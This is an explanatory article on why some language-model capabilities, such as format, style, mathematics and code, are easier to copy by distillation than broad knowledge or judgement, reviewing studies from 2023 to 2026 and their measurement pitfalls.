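# Why some AI capabilities are easier than others to copy by distillation

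## What does it mean to copy a capability from a model's answers?

Distillation trains one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and more capable, and the aim is usually a student that does much of the same work at lower cost. The technical paper *KDFP* (2026) traces the idea to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 generated synthetic data with large models and trained small classifiers on it. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues instead trained students to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible output, which carry more information than its top choice alone.

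Most current work applies distillation to large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A student model can learn output formats, and much of mathematics and code, from little data. It learns broad factual knowledge, long tasks that involve tools, and open-ended judgement less well, and the reason for this difference is not obvious.

Firms routinely distil their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method "widely used and legitimate" and notes that AI laboratories use it to make smaller, cheaper versions for their customers. The dispute is about copying without the owner's consent, as in the campaigns against Claude that Anthropic attributes to three other laboratories. How much such copying matters is also open to argument. Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) urges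 policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they lock in new restrictions. The basic procedure is the same with or without consent, but a firm that distils its own model can see far more of the teacher.

### From questions to a trained student

In distillation, the trainer gives the teacher model a set of questions, collects its answers, and trains the student model on the question-answer pairs. The trainer then tests the student on questions that were not in the training set, because a student that had only memorised its training answers could look capable on the original questions.

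*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tests ways of protecting a model from copying, and its baseline run, without any protection, is a simple example of copying. Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion adjustable numbers, or weights, answered 10,000 prompts once each: 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests such as explanations and creative writing. Jiang then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model half the size, on the answers and tested it on competition mathematics, Python programming and conversation.

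The training step in such a run is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation from text, treats it as the standard method when the trainer has only the teacher's text. The student reads a question together with the teacher's answer. At each position in the answer, the training program looks up the probability p that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote, and computes a penalty of −log p. If the student gave that token a probability of 10%, the penalty is about 2.3 (with natural logarithms); at 50% it is about 0.7. The program then adjusts the student's weights slightly to lower the total penalty, and repeats this over the whole set of examples, often several times. Only the answer's tokens count towards the penalty, so the student learns to answer such questions but not to write them.

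### What the trainer can see

The answers in Jiang's run were text. A trainer may see more or less than that, and what the trainer sees is called the access mode. The main modes differ as follows for the question "What is 17 × 24?"

| Access mode | What the trainer sees |
|---|---|
| Final answers | "408", with whatever explanation the teacher includes in its reply |
| Full text with traces | The reply, and before it the teacher's working: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, a check, the sum |
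| Top few token scores | The text, plus the probabilities of a handful of likely tokens at each position |
| All token scores | The text, plus a score for every token in the teacher's vocabulary at each position |

The working in the second row is a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that many recent models write before the final answer. The scores in the last row are logits, from which a model computes its probabilities. Researchers call distillation white-box when the trainer can read the teacher's token probabilities or internal activity, and black-box when the trainer has only the teacher's text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this distinction and points out that white-box methods are impractical for proprietary models.

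Commercial providers differ in how much of a model's reasoning they let customers see. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, states that customers receive a summary of Claude's reasoning or, by default on newer models, no reasoning text at all; no setting returns the raw trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that customers pay for the reasoning tokens but can read only a summary, and *Gemini thinking* states that Google offers summaries on request. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, by contrast, describes a programming interface that returns the chain of thought alongside the answer.

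Token scores are harder to get. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide it has since archived, showed developers how to obtain the probabilities of up to five likely tokens at each position. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most frontier models do not expose their logits. A trainer who wants all the scores generally needs to own the teacher or use one whose weights are public.

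Even when its reasoning trace is hidden, a chat model often explains its method in its reply to a mathematics question. "Final answers" can therefore mean a bare number in one experiment and a full written solution in another. This difference matters a good deal when comparing results, and more for some subjects than for others.

### Why text alone is enough, and why it does not yield the weights

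Suppose the teacher gives the next word a 70% probability of being "so" and a 30% probability of being "therefore". A trainer with access to all the scores can train the student to match both numbers. If the trainer has only the text, the student sees one word, such as "so", and learns from it as though the teacher had been certain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this is the only change in the mathematics. With full scores, the training penalty measures the distance between the teacher's and the student's probabilities at each position. When only text is available, the calculation assigns a teacher probability of 100% to the token it produced, and the penalty becomes the −log p of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where p is the student's probability for that token.

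Text is therefore a noisier signal of the same kind. Across many sampled answers, "so" will appear about seven times in ten, and the student's probabilities will move towards the teacher's. Without the scores, the student needs more examples to learn the same thing, especially where the teacher's less likely choices carry information.

Copying a capability this way does not recover the teacher's weights. Training changes the student's own weights, and the student may differ from the teacher in size and design. Very different sets of weights can also produce the same answers, so a student that matches the teacher's answers need not match its weights. As Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a student can reproduce valuable abilities even though its trainer never obtains the teacher's parameters or training data. Someone who stole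 the weights would get every capability, but a student trained on answers gets only what it can learn from them, which is why one capability can be easy to copy and another hard even when both come from the same teacher.

### Sounding like the teacher and being right

In the multiplication example, 17 × 24, the teacher writes, "Let's break this down. 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so the answer is 408." One student writes, "Let's break this down. 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 58, so the answer is 398." Another writes, "25 seventeens make 425; take one away and you have 408." The first student has high fidelity, meaning that its output closely resembles the teacher's, but only the second has the capability, meaning that it does the task correctly.

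Liu and colleagues found this split in real students. They used a Llama model with 70 billion weights as the teacher and one with 8 billion as the student, allowed 1,000 questions per run, and compared several ways of turning the answers into training data. A student trained on the teacher's complete responses averaged 61.10% on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, and one trained on only the essential content of the responses averaged 61.05%. The first did better on school mathematics (85% against 77%) and worse on a broad test of academic knowledge (59% against 63%). The researchers also measured how closely each student's text matched the teacher's on a separate set of open-ended prompts, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical and values near 0 mean no more alike than unrelated sentences. The first student scored 0.337 and the second 0.073, so anyone judging ability by resemblance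 would have badly underestimated the second.

Perfect resemblance has a limit of its own, because a perfect imitator also reproduces the teacher's mistakes. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) derives this in a simple mathematical model. Write t₀ for the correct output, t for the teacher's and s for the student's, and measure error as half the average squared difference. The student's true error, minus its distance from the teacher, then equals

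½ · average of (t₀ − t)² + average of (t₀ − t)(t − s).

As the student approaches the teacher, t − s shrinks to zero, and so does the second term, leaving only the teacher's own error. A trainer who measures only how closely the student matches the teacher would see steady progress to the end and never notice this error.

### Measuring the gain

A capability score shows how good the student is. It leaves open how much the student gained by distillation, because the student could already do something before training began. The student as it stood at that point is the base model. A common measure compares the student's gain with the gain that was available:

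gap recovered = (student − base) / (teacher − base)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the base model answers 20% of a test correctly, the teacher 80%, and the student after training 65%. The student gained 45 of a possible 60 points, so it recovered 75% of the gap. Now suppose another student scores 78% on the same kind of test, and its teacher scores 90%. If its base model also scored 78%, this student recovered none of the gap, even though it scored higher than the first student.

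This mistake is most likely when researchers start with strong students. Jiang chose a capable base model, reasonably assuming that a real copier would do the same. His ordinary student solved 67.8% of the competition mathematics problems, but we can't tell from that figure how much of its ability came from the teacher.

A ratio of zero means the student made no progress towards the teacher, and 100% means it caught up. A student that passes its teacher scores above 100%. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds that a negative value means the student got worse, and that the ratio makes sense only if the teacher started ahead. That paper calls the ratio "distillation effectiveness", but Jiang uses the same name for the score of a student trained on protected answers divided by the score of one trained on unprotected answers.

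The ratio is unreliable when the teacher's lead over the base model is small. If the base model scores 78% and the teacher 80% on a test of 500 questions, the whole gap is ten questions, and a student that gets five more right by luck would appear to have closed half of it. For this reason, *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of very small students that summarise and label text, reports the gain in points beside every ratio. It also shows that a single average can hide large differences. In its summaries, distillation closed 92% of the gap in length but 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the source text.

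### Three meanings of "easy to copy"

People who call a capability easy to copy may mean that the student needs few examples, that it closes much of the gap with the teacher however many examples that takes, or that the skill holds up on questions unlike those in the training set. A capability can be easy in one of these senses and hard in another.

The number of examples is the hardest of these to count. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, trained students on a single question and recovered 69% of the gap in mathematics, 73% in programming, 66% in instruction following and 64% in tool use. However, the student wrote 64 attempts at its question for every update, over hundreds of updates, and the trainer used the teacher's token scores to correct the attempts throughout. One question produced tens of thousands of corrected positions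 per update. The teachers were also closely related to their students. The result is good evidence that a student can learn a lot from few questions when the trainer sees the teacher's scores, but weak evidence about what one written answer would teach.

A small number of examples can mislead in another way. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of questions from 100 to 10,000, the accuracy of students trained on complete responses stayed roughly level. The first hundred answers may have taught nearly everything the teacher's text had to offer, or the base model, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, may have had most of the ability from the start. Only a comparison with the base model's own score can distinguish these explanations.

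Whether a skill holds on unfamiliar questions depends on how much the test differs from the training set. Jiang drew both his mathematics prompts and his mathematics test from the same public collection of competition problems. The test problems are new to the student but share the topics and style of its training problems. A high score could equally reflect a general gain in mathematical reasoning or a narrower skill that would fail on a different kind of problem.

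## Which capabilities have students copied well, and which badly?

To compare domains fairly, researchers have to keep the teacher, student and training method the same and change only the subject. Few studies do this. In the best-known early one, from 2023, the students picked up a chatbot's manner almost completely but showed no improvement in programming or mathematics, a result that looks odd today.

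### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

By the spring of 2023, several groups had trained small public models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched it. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Their students were a 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2 and two versions of LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained the students on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had already posted online. These included about 50,000 dialogues from the website ShareGPT and 27,000 answers from a collection that compares ChatGPT's answers with human ones.

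About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers left out programming prompts because they did not think crowd workers could judge the answers reliably.

On scored tests, by contrast, the students trained on the broad mix of conversations did no better than their base models on any of them and worse on some. The tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects; Natural Questions, which asks for facts about people and things in Wikipedia; HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems added in the conference version of the paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024). Starting from a larger base model improved the students'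 results, but adding more conversations did not.

The crowd workers had been responding largely to style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA before distillation also wrote a list 13% of the time, and the student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list only 83% of the time, so the student closed 97% of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT on this measure. In one of the paper's examples, which asks how a machine-learning method called actor-critic improves on an older one, both ChatGPT and the student wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the student's was wrong throughout.

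Gudibande and colleagues also trained students on a single kind of task. For facts, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. For summarization, they collected ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages and tested the students on news articles. The table gives the scores, with the share of the gap recovered in brackets.

| Test and student | Before training | After broad chat data | After targeted data | ChatGPT |
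|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 (−50%) | 22 (36%) | 31 |
| Facts, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 (−45%) | 27 (64%) | 31 |
| News summaries, 7 billion | 22.1 | 28.7 (37%) | 29.2 (40%) | 39.9 |
| News summaries, 13 billion | 27.3 | 30.7 (27%) | 33.6 (50%) | 39.9 |

The researchers concluded that copying one specific behaviour is far more feasible than copying everything a model can do. On summaries, targeted data gave the 7-billion-parameter student a small advantage and the larger student a clear one. On facts, the advantage was large for both, though much of it may come from the format of the answers. The factual test accepts only an exact match with a known short answer, and the targeted examples all had answers of a few words, so a student that had merely learned to answer briefly would score higher without knowing any more facts. A student that had learned from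 chat to answer in full paragraphs would lose points for the same reason, and the researchers suspect that conversational training data suited the tests badly. The larger student therefore probably learned fewer facts than the 64% suggests and lost fewer than the −45% suggests.

They ran no targeted experiment in mathematics or programming, so their results show only that training on ordinary conversations with ChatGPT did not make the base models of the day better at either subject, not that neither could be copied. Two years later, mathematics and code had become the standard examples of capabilities that a student can learn from a teacher's text. By then researchers had better base models, questions chosen for the subject, and teachers whose reasoning traces they could read. Any explanation of why these subjects are easy to copy also has to account for the earlier results.

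### A million worked solutions

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project to build public training data for reasoning, includes all three of those changes. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Jiang later used in *DistillGuard*. The final teacher was QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning. Of the 1.2 million training examples, 850,000 were in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. Each example had a question, a reasoning trace and an answer.

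The next table shows some of the tests. The "before" column gives the scores of a model that the paper lists with no training data or method. This model appears to be the student before distillation.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 15.0 | 69.0 |
| AMC 2023, easier competition mathematics | 53.0 | 93.5 |
| MATH-500, mixed mathematics problems | 70.8 | 90.0 |
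| HMMT February 2025, harder competition mathematics | 2.0 | 42.7 |
| CodeElo, competitive programming | 5.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, problems from June 2024 to January 2025 | 16.3 | 51.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 24.6 | 53.7 |
| JEEBench, engineering entrance exam problems | 33.9 | 72.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple-choice questions | 12.7 | 10.2 |

The gains in mathematics, code and science are very large, and they hold on tests that weren't used to design the training set. Guha and colleagues set aside HMMT, the later LiveCodeBench problems, AIME 2025 and Humanity's Last Exam until they had settled their method. On AIME 2025, the student's score rose from 8.0 to 53.3. But these tests use new problems of a familiar kind, so the results are weak evidence of ability in mathematics or programming that looks nothing like a contest.

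Training on a million worked solutions in mathematics, code and science did not improve scores at all on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. The paper compares eight trained models on this test, some from other groups and some trained by reinforcement learning (in which a model practises and is rewarded for correct results), and none scored above 12.4.

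Two of the mathematics tests have little room left to show progress. On MATH-500, all eight models scored between 86.8 and 90.2, although their training sets ranged from 57,000 to 3.9 million examples. Most scores on AMC 2023 were between 87 and 94, but the same models scored from 19.0 to 42.7 on HMMT. A researcher who used only MATH-500 might conclude that mathematical ability stops improving early, when the test has too few hard problems to show further gains.

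### How many examples did it take?

While designing their data, Guha and colleagues trained many students on sets of 316 to 31,600 examples. Scores rose with the size of the set, steadily in mathematics and code and less regularly in science. The student's average score on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500 began at 46, reached 72 in the best run on 31,600 mathematics examples, and rose to 84 in the final model. Its average on three programming tests began at 17, reached 30 in the best run on 31,600 code examples, and rose to 43 in the final model. With 31,600 examples, the student therefore made about two-thirds of its eventual gain in mathematics and about half in code. This is only a rough comparison, because the smaller runs covered one subject each while the final run mixed three, and because the mathematics average includes the two tests on which scores were close to the maximum.

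Training on smaller sets could fail to improve a student. A model trained on the project's earlier dataset of 17,000 examples scored 14.3 on AIME 2024, about the same as the untrained student, and 27.4 on the older LiveCodeBench problems, well below the untrained student's 36.2. Later models in the series reached 29.3 on AIME 2024 with 114,000 examples, 60.7 with a million and 69.0 with 1.2 million. Fu and colleagues improved a student with a single question, but they had the teacher's token scores.

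Each model in the series differed from the one before in more than the number of examples. Between the last two, the dataset grew by a fifth and the score on AIME 2025 rose from 38.7 to 53.3, but the researchers also changed the questions, the filtering and the teacher. The choice of questions mattered a good deal. Students trained on the two best sources of programming questions averaged 27.3 on code, against 20.8 for students trained on a mix of sixteen sources. The number of different questions mattered less. In science, students did about as well with sixteen answers to each of some 2,000 questions as with one answer to each of 31,600.

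QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and code, even though DeepSeek-R1 beat it by 9 points on CodeElo, 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench. Students that learned mathematics from QwQ-32B averaged 71.6 on the mathematics tests, compared with 64.8 for those that learned from DeepSeek-R1. In code, the averages were 29.5 and 27.2.

Guha and colleagues found that training only on verified answers lowered a student's mathematics scores. They collected 63,200 answers to mathematics questions. The student averaged 61.4 on mathematics when trained on 31,600 answers that a GPT model had verified, 64.8 when trained on 31,600 chosen at random, and 65.6 when trained on all of them. In code and science, no filter they compared clearly beat keeping every answer, so the final dataset has no answer filter. The result is surprising, but the teacher was strong, and its traces may teach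 something even when the final answer is wrong. Verification by a language model is also less reliable than running a program against unit tests.

### Gains that cross from one subject to another

A student's score in one subject also depends on what else it was trained on. In the runs with QwQ-32B, training on code alone raised the mathematics average from 46 to 59. Training on mathematics alone raised the science average from 29 to 53 but seems to have lowered the code average from 17 to 11. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports a similar effect in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the answers and the teacher corrects them. Students trained only on code or science questions generally improved in mathematics. Some of what the students learned evidently applied to several subjects, so a domain may seem easy to copy partly because training in other domains also improves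 it.

Teaching a student several subjects at once can also reduce how much it learns in one of them. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) describes students that learned from several expert teachers at once, each in a different domain. Under a baseline method, students kept 14% to 32% of the mathematics expert's gain, depending on their size. When the researchers rebalanced the strength of the feedback from each domain, students kept 61% to 90%. A student that learned only from the mathematics expert also kept much more than the baseline students. In a different set of models, however, students already learned a good deal of the mathematics under the baseline, and rebalancing brought no clear improvement. A low mathematics score after mixed training may therefore reflect competition from the other subjects, and the same student might have learned mathematics well if it had been taught nothing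 else.

### Facts and reasoning under one method

Ordinary tests make it hard to tell whether a student has learned new facts or become better at using old ones, since most questions require both knowledge and skill in using it. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated the two by using tables of random digits as the facts. A table might give 9 for the pair 1 and 5. The digits followed no rule, so a model had to memorize them. The student had already learned 20 of the 25 tables at the start.

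The "skill" was a way of combining look-ups. In a chain, each step uses the previous step's result, while in a branching problem the model works out separate parts, stores the results, and joins them later. The student could already do chains but almost never solved a branching problem. Tang and Yang then made two teachers from copies of the student, one that had learned the five missing tables and another that could solve branching problems. They ran the experiment with four small models from three families.

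Students of the branching teacher solved 79.1% of problems whose branching pattern neither they nor their teacher had seen before, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher had nothing new to teach. Students of the fact teacher correctly answered an average of 13.1% of questions about the missing tables, and the best of the four models reached 33%. On problems that chained several of the missing facts together, the average fell to 0.5%. A trial with real material had similar results, with distillation improving competition mathematics by 6.5 points but not improving answers to questions about recent facts.

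This is the cleanest comparison of the two domains, but it differs from copying a commercial model because the students saw the teacher's probabilities for every token and learned by correcting their own answers. Training usually measured the distance between the two models' probabilities with reverse KL. When Tang and Yang used forward KL instead, which swaps the two models in the formula, much of the factual learning came back. Facts can therefore pass from teacher to student, but with reverse KL they passed far less readily than a way of reasoning did.

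### Six ways of learning from the same teacher

Liu and colleagues compared six training methods on their Llama pair (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct teaching Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), with only the teacher's text to learn from. One method trains the student on complete responses, and another on "parsed" answers, which keep only the essential content. A third starts with a few questions and generates more from templates and the teacher's replies. The other three also use the student's own attempts. One repeatedly compares them with the teacher's responses, another trains the student to prefer the teacher's response to its own, and the last trains a second model to tell the two apart and rewards the student for fooling it.

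With 1,000 questions each, no method was best at everything.

| Test | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 56.0, parsed answers | 48.4, fooling a second model |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 72.2, complete responses | 66.4, repeated comparison |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 63.4, parsed answers | 35.1, fooling a second model |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 33.9, generated questions | 26.2, fooling a second model |
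| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 68.3, fooling a second model | 61.0, generated questions |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 86.1, fooling a second model | 77.5, parsed answers |

The method that scored highest in school mathematics (GSM8K) scored lowest in academic knowledge (MMLU), 28 points below parsed answers. Its student also wrote badly, and more than half of its four-word sequences on open-ended prompts were repeats. Parsed answers gave the highest score on MMLU, the lowest on GSM8K, and little resemblance to the teacher. GSM8K is the only one of the six tests on which the student has to write out a solution. On the others it only has to give the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones, so a student that no longer shows its working loses points mainly in mathematics.

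The ranking also changed with the models. With the Llama pair, the complete responses scored two points higher than the generated questions. In another part of the study, Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to teach Qwen2.5-7B, and the generated questions averaged 63.3% and the complete responses 57.6%. A claim that a domain is easy to copy may therefore hold for one method and one pair of models but not for others.

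Training on more questions did not reliably help. The researchers ran four of the methods with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 questions. Training the student to prefer the teacher's responses raised its average slightly, from 60.9% to 61.4%. Training on complete responses left the average almost unchanged, while training on generated questions lowered it from 59.9% to 57.7% and training on parsed answers lowered it from 61.7% to 56.3%. The students trained on complete responses also became less like their teacher. Their similarity score fell from 0.343 to 0.139, and the share of repeated four-word sequences rose from 12% to 46%.

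On average, these students probably gained little or nothing from the teacher. The benchmark gives no score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training, so nobody can calculate the gap recovered, but the benchmark's training settings offer a clue. The student that learned from complete responses saw each one once and adjusted its weights after every 32 examples, so with 100 questions it made only three or four small adjustments. It can hardly have changed much by then, yet it already scored 60.7%, and another 9,900 answers did not raise its score. At 100 questions, the four methods also produced students that were nearly indistinguishable in accuracy, similarity to the teacher and repetition, as one would expect if all four were still close to the model they started from. Scores on single subjects may have moved in opposite directions, and only a test of the untrained student could settle that.

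The choice of training questions may explain some of this. Four-fifths were general chat requests, and about 6% were mathematics problems, or some 60 in a run of 1,000. In that respect the benchmark is more like the ChatGPT study of 2023 than *OpenThoughts*. However, its student was already good at school mathematics, so it had less to learn. The benchmark has no programming test. Five of its six tests have a counterpart among the sources of the training questions, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar material.

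### The domains compared

The table compares the main domains on each of the three meanings of "easy to copy". Results marked "with token scores" come from Fu and colleagues' single-question experiment, and a dash means none of these studies tested that point.

| Domain | Few examples | Much of the gap closed | Holds on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and style | Unclear: students matched ChatGPT's tone by 20 million tokens, the smallest amount listed | Yes: 97% for the use of lists | Yes, on new chat prompts |
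| Mathematics | From text, no: 17,000 examples left AIME 2024 unchanged. With token scores, yes: 69% of the gap from one question | Yes with token scores; very large gains from a million worked solutions | Yes, on new competitions; — for other kinds of mathematics |
| Code | From text, no: 17,000 examples brought no gain. With token scores, yes: 73% of the gap from one question | Yes with token scores; large gains from a million worked solutions | Yes, on newer contest problems; — for larger software projects |
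| Broad factual knowledge | Unclear: 6,000 targeted pairs raised scores, perhaps by teaching short answers | No, from general chat data | No: scores on Natural Questions fell after training on general chat |
| Long tasks with tools | — (for tool use in general, 64% of the gap from one question with token scores) | — | — |
| Open-ended judgement | — | Unclear: crowd workers liked the students' answers but missed factual errors | — |

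## Why are format and style copied from so few examples?

A student can copy format and style from few examples because the teacher repeats them across topics. A teacher that puts its final answers in a box does so whether the problem concerns triangles or compound interest, so every solution in the training set teaches the student the same rule. An answer about the capital of Peru and an answer about tax law may share their headings, bullet points and closing summary, but the facts in one don't help the student learn the facts in the other.

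A format rule also changes very few of the student's choices. Suppose the teacher answers in JSON, a notation for data that programs can read, and the student would normally begin with "Sure, here is". If the student gives the opening brace a probability of 2%, the training penalty at that position is 3.9. But the base model was trained on a lot of JSON, so once the brace is in place, it already gives the punctuation that follows a high probability. A token with 95% probability adds a penalty of only 0.05, so to teach the format, training mostly has to correct the first token.

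### Ten conventions in one response

A teacher's style might consist of ten yes-or-no conventions, such as whether it uses headings, restates the question, or ends with a summary. If the conventions are independent, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible styles, and picking out the right one takes 10 bits of information. If all ten conventions are visible in every response, a single clean response is in principle enough to identify the style.

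A student model needs repeated examples of a format or style convention to follow it reliably, because supervised fine-tuning shifts its probabilities a little at a time. Teachers are also inconsistent. ChatGPT, for example, did not always use a list again when it answered the same question a second time, so one response can be a poor guide to its usual format.

The student must also learn when each convention applies. If the ten conventions vary freely across five kinds of request, there are up to 50 bits to learn, and the training set needs at least one response of each kind. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on 1,000 school mathematics problems whose solutions all ended with four hash signs and a number. The training set included no other kind of request, so it had no examples without this ending. When asked about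 other subjects, the models mostly answered in ordinary prose but still added the hash signs and a number at the end.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from raw text, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. The paper called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means turning a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant.

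To test this idea, researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Most of the answers came from web forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote many of the rest. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

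Even smaller additions had visible effects. An early version of the model often failed when a request specified the structure of the answer. After the researchers added six examples with formatting constraints to the training set, the model could write a marketing plan with every section the user had asked for, although the set contained no marketing plans. They tried only a few such requests, so this result is at most suggestive. They more carefully measured the effect of adding 30 conversations. Across ten test conversations, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46.

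People wrote LIMA's examples, so this was not distillation, although the training step was the same. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) studied what such training changes, and they included a distilled student, Vicuna. They had a tuned model answer a question, then checked how highly the untuned version ranked each token of the answer, given the tokens before it. When they compared Llama 2 with its chat version, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were the untuned model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. In all three pairs they compared, including Llama 2 and Vicuna, fewer than one token in ten fell outside the top three.

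Those few tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or the beginnings of refusals and warnings. They were more common near the start of an answer. When the tuned model named the Chihuahua and gave its weight and length, for example, the untuned model would have chosen most of the same words. Lin and colleagues concluded that the model already had the knowledge before tuning. They then got assistant-like answers from untuned models by putting only a written instruction and three well-styled examples in the prompt.

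Their count overstates how alike the models are, because at every position the untuned model was continuing text that the tuned model had written. Without that text, it might have repeated the question or gone off topic, and it would never have reached the sentence about the Chihuahua.

### What more data changes

A change that affects only a few tokens can still be complex. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of chess, where a weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but it could be very hard to work out which of the other 5% of moves to change, and how. For basic instruction following, they found that the change is simple. They wrote three rules by hand, which gradually raised the chance of ending the answer, discouraged repetition, and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words. With these rules, an untuned Llama 2 model won 24.4% of comparisons against a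 version tuned on LIMA's data, up from 2.4% without them.

In mathematics, changing a small number of tokens can affect whether an answer is correct. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. As the base model wrote solutions to AIME 2024 problems, the researchers substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two differed sharply. Replacing about 4% of the tokens, or 38 per solution, raised accuracy from about 8% to 25%, which matched the trained model. Supervised fine-tuning changes more tokens than this, but the experiment shows that a change to few tokens isn't necessarily superficial. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeats Lin and colleagues' count on a model tuned for reasoning and finds proportions close to theirs for chat, with 78.9% of tokens unchanged and 5.5% outside the base model's top three choices.

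Style and reasoning are also hard to separate completely. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the part of tuning that mainly restyles answers, often into numbered steps. In one example, starting the answer with "To find" led the model to work through the problem in order, and it reached the right answer more often that way. A student model that copies only a solution's layout may therefore also improve a little at mathematics.

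Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning models on growing sets of examples. Errors of format and style levelled off after about 100 examples, while errors of reasoning kept falling as the set grew to thousands. Each doubling of the set raised scores in mathematics, programming and multi-step questions by roughly the same factor. A Llama 3 model tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples solved 14.7% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while one tuned on 1,000 mathematics examples solved 46.5%. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes a model with a billion weights that similarly learned the structure of a solution from examples of form alone and improved its reasoning later, through reinforcement learning.

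Raghavendra and colleagues also taught models about 100 news events that happened after their pretraining data ended. A model that had first been trained on multi-step questions learned and used the new facts better than the base model. Fine-tuning can therefore add knowledge as well as style, which contradicts the strict form of the hypothesis.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides were partly talking past each other, because nobody had said how good a model must become or how much information counts as little. They define the complexity of a task, for a given model and target score, as the length in bits of the shortest program that gets the model to that score. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. They compress any text in the program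 using the model's own predictions, so a token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, and text the model already expects adds almost nothing to the program's length. This is the same quantity as the training penalty in supervised fine-tuning, in different units.

By this measure, a small program can make a large difference. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as 545 characters of plain text, raised a pretrained model with 32 billion weights to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the three pretrained models in the study had scored above 29.6% without help. Gaining about six more points, to reach 78.4%, took a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long. Both sides of the argument can therefore be right, since the first large gain may need very little information and the last few points a great deal. These lengths are upper limits, because shorter programs might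 exist.

On the same measure, the best instruction-following scores required programs of slightly over 10 million bits. The test, IFEval, checks whether a model obeys explicit requirements that change between requests, such as a word limit. Ten fixed conventions require far fewer bits, partly because the 10-bit figure assumes that the student already knows the possible conventions.

The same difference appears in JSON output. A student that must always use one fixed set of fields has a single rule to learn, but a general-purpose model must follow whatever schema (a description of the fields and the type of value each one takes) the user supplies. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 40,000 different schemas and found that even the latest models still struggled to produce valid output.

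### Valid form and wrong values

Newer models rarely make that mistake, but their output can be correctly formatted and still have the wrong content. If a customer asks for a table for four, a model can send the restaurant's booking system a correctly formatted request for a table for two, and the system will accept it.

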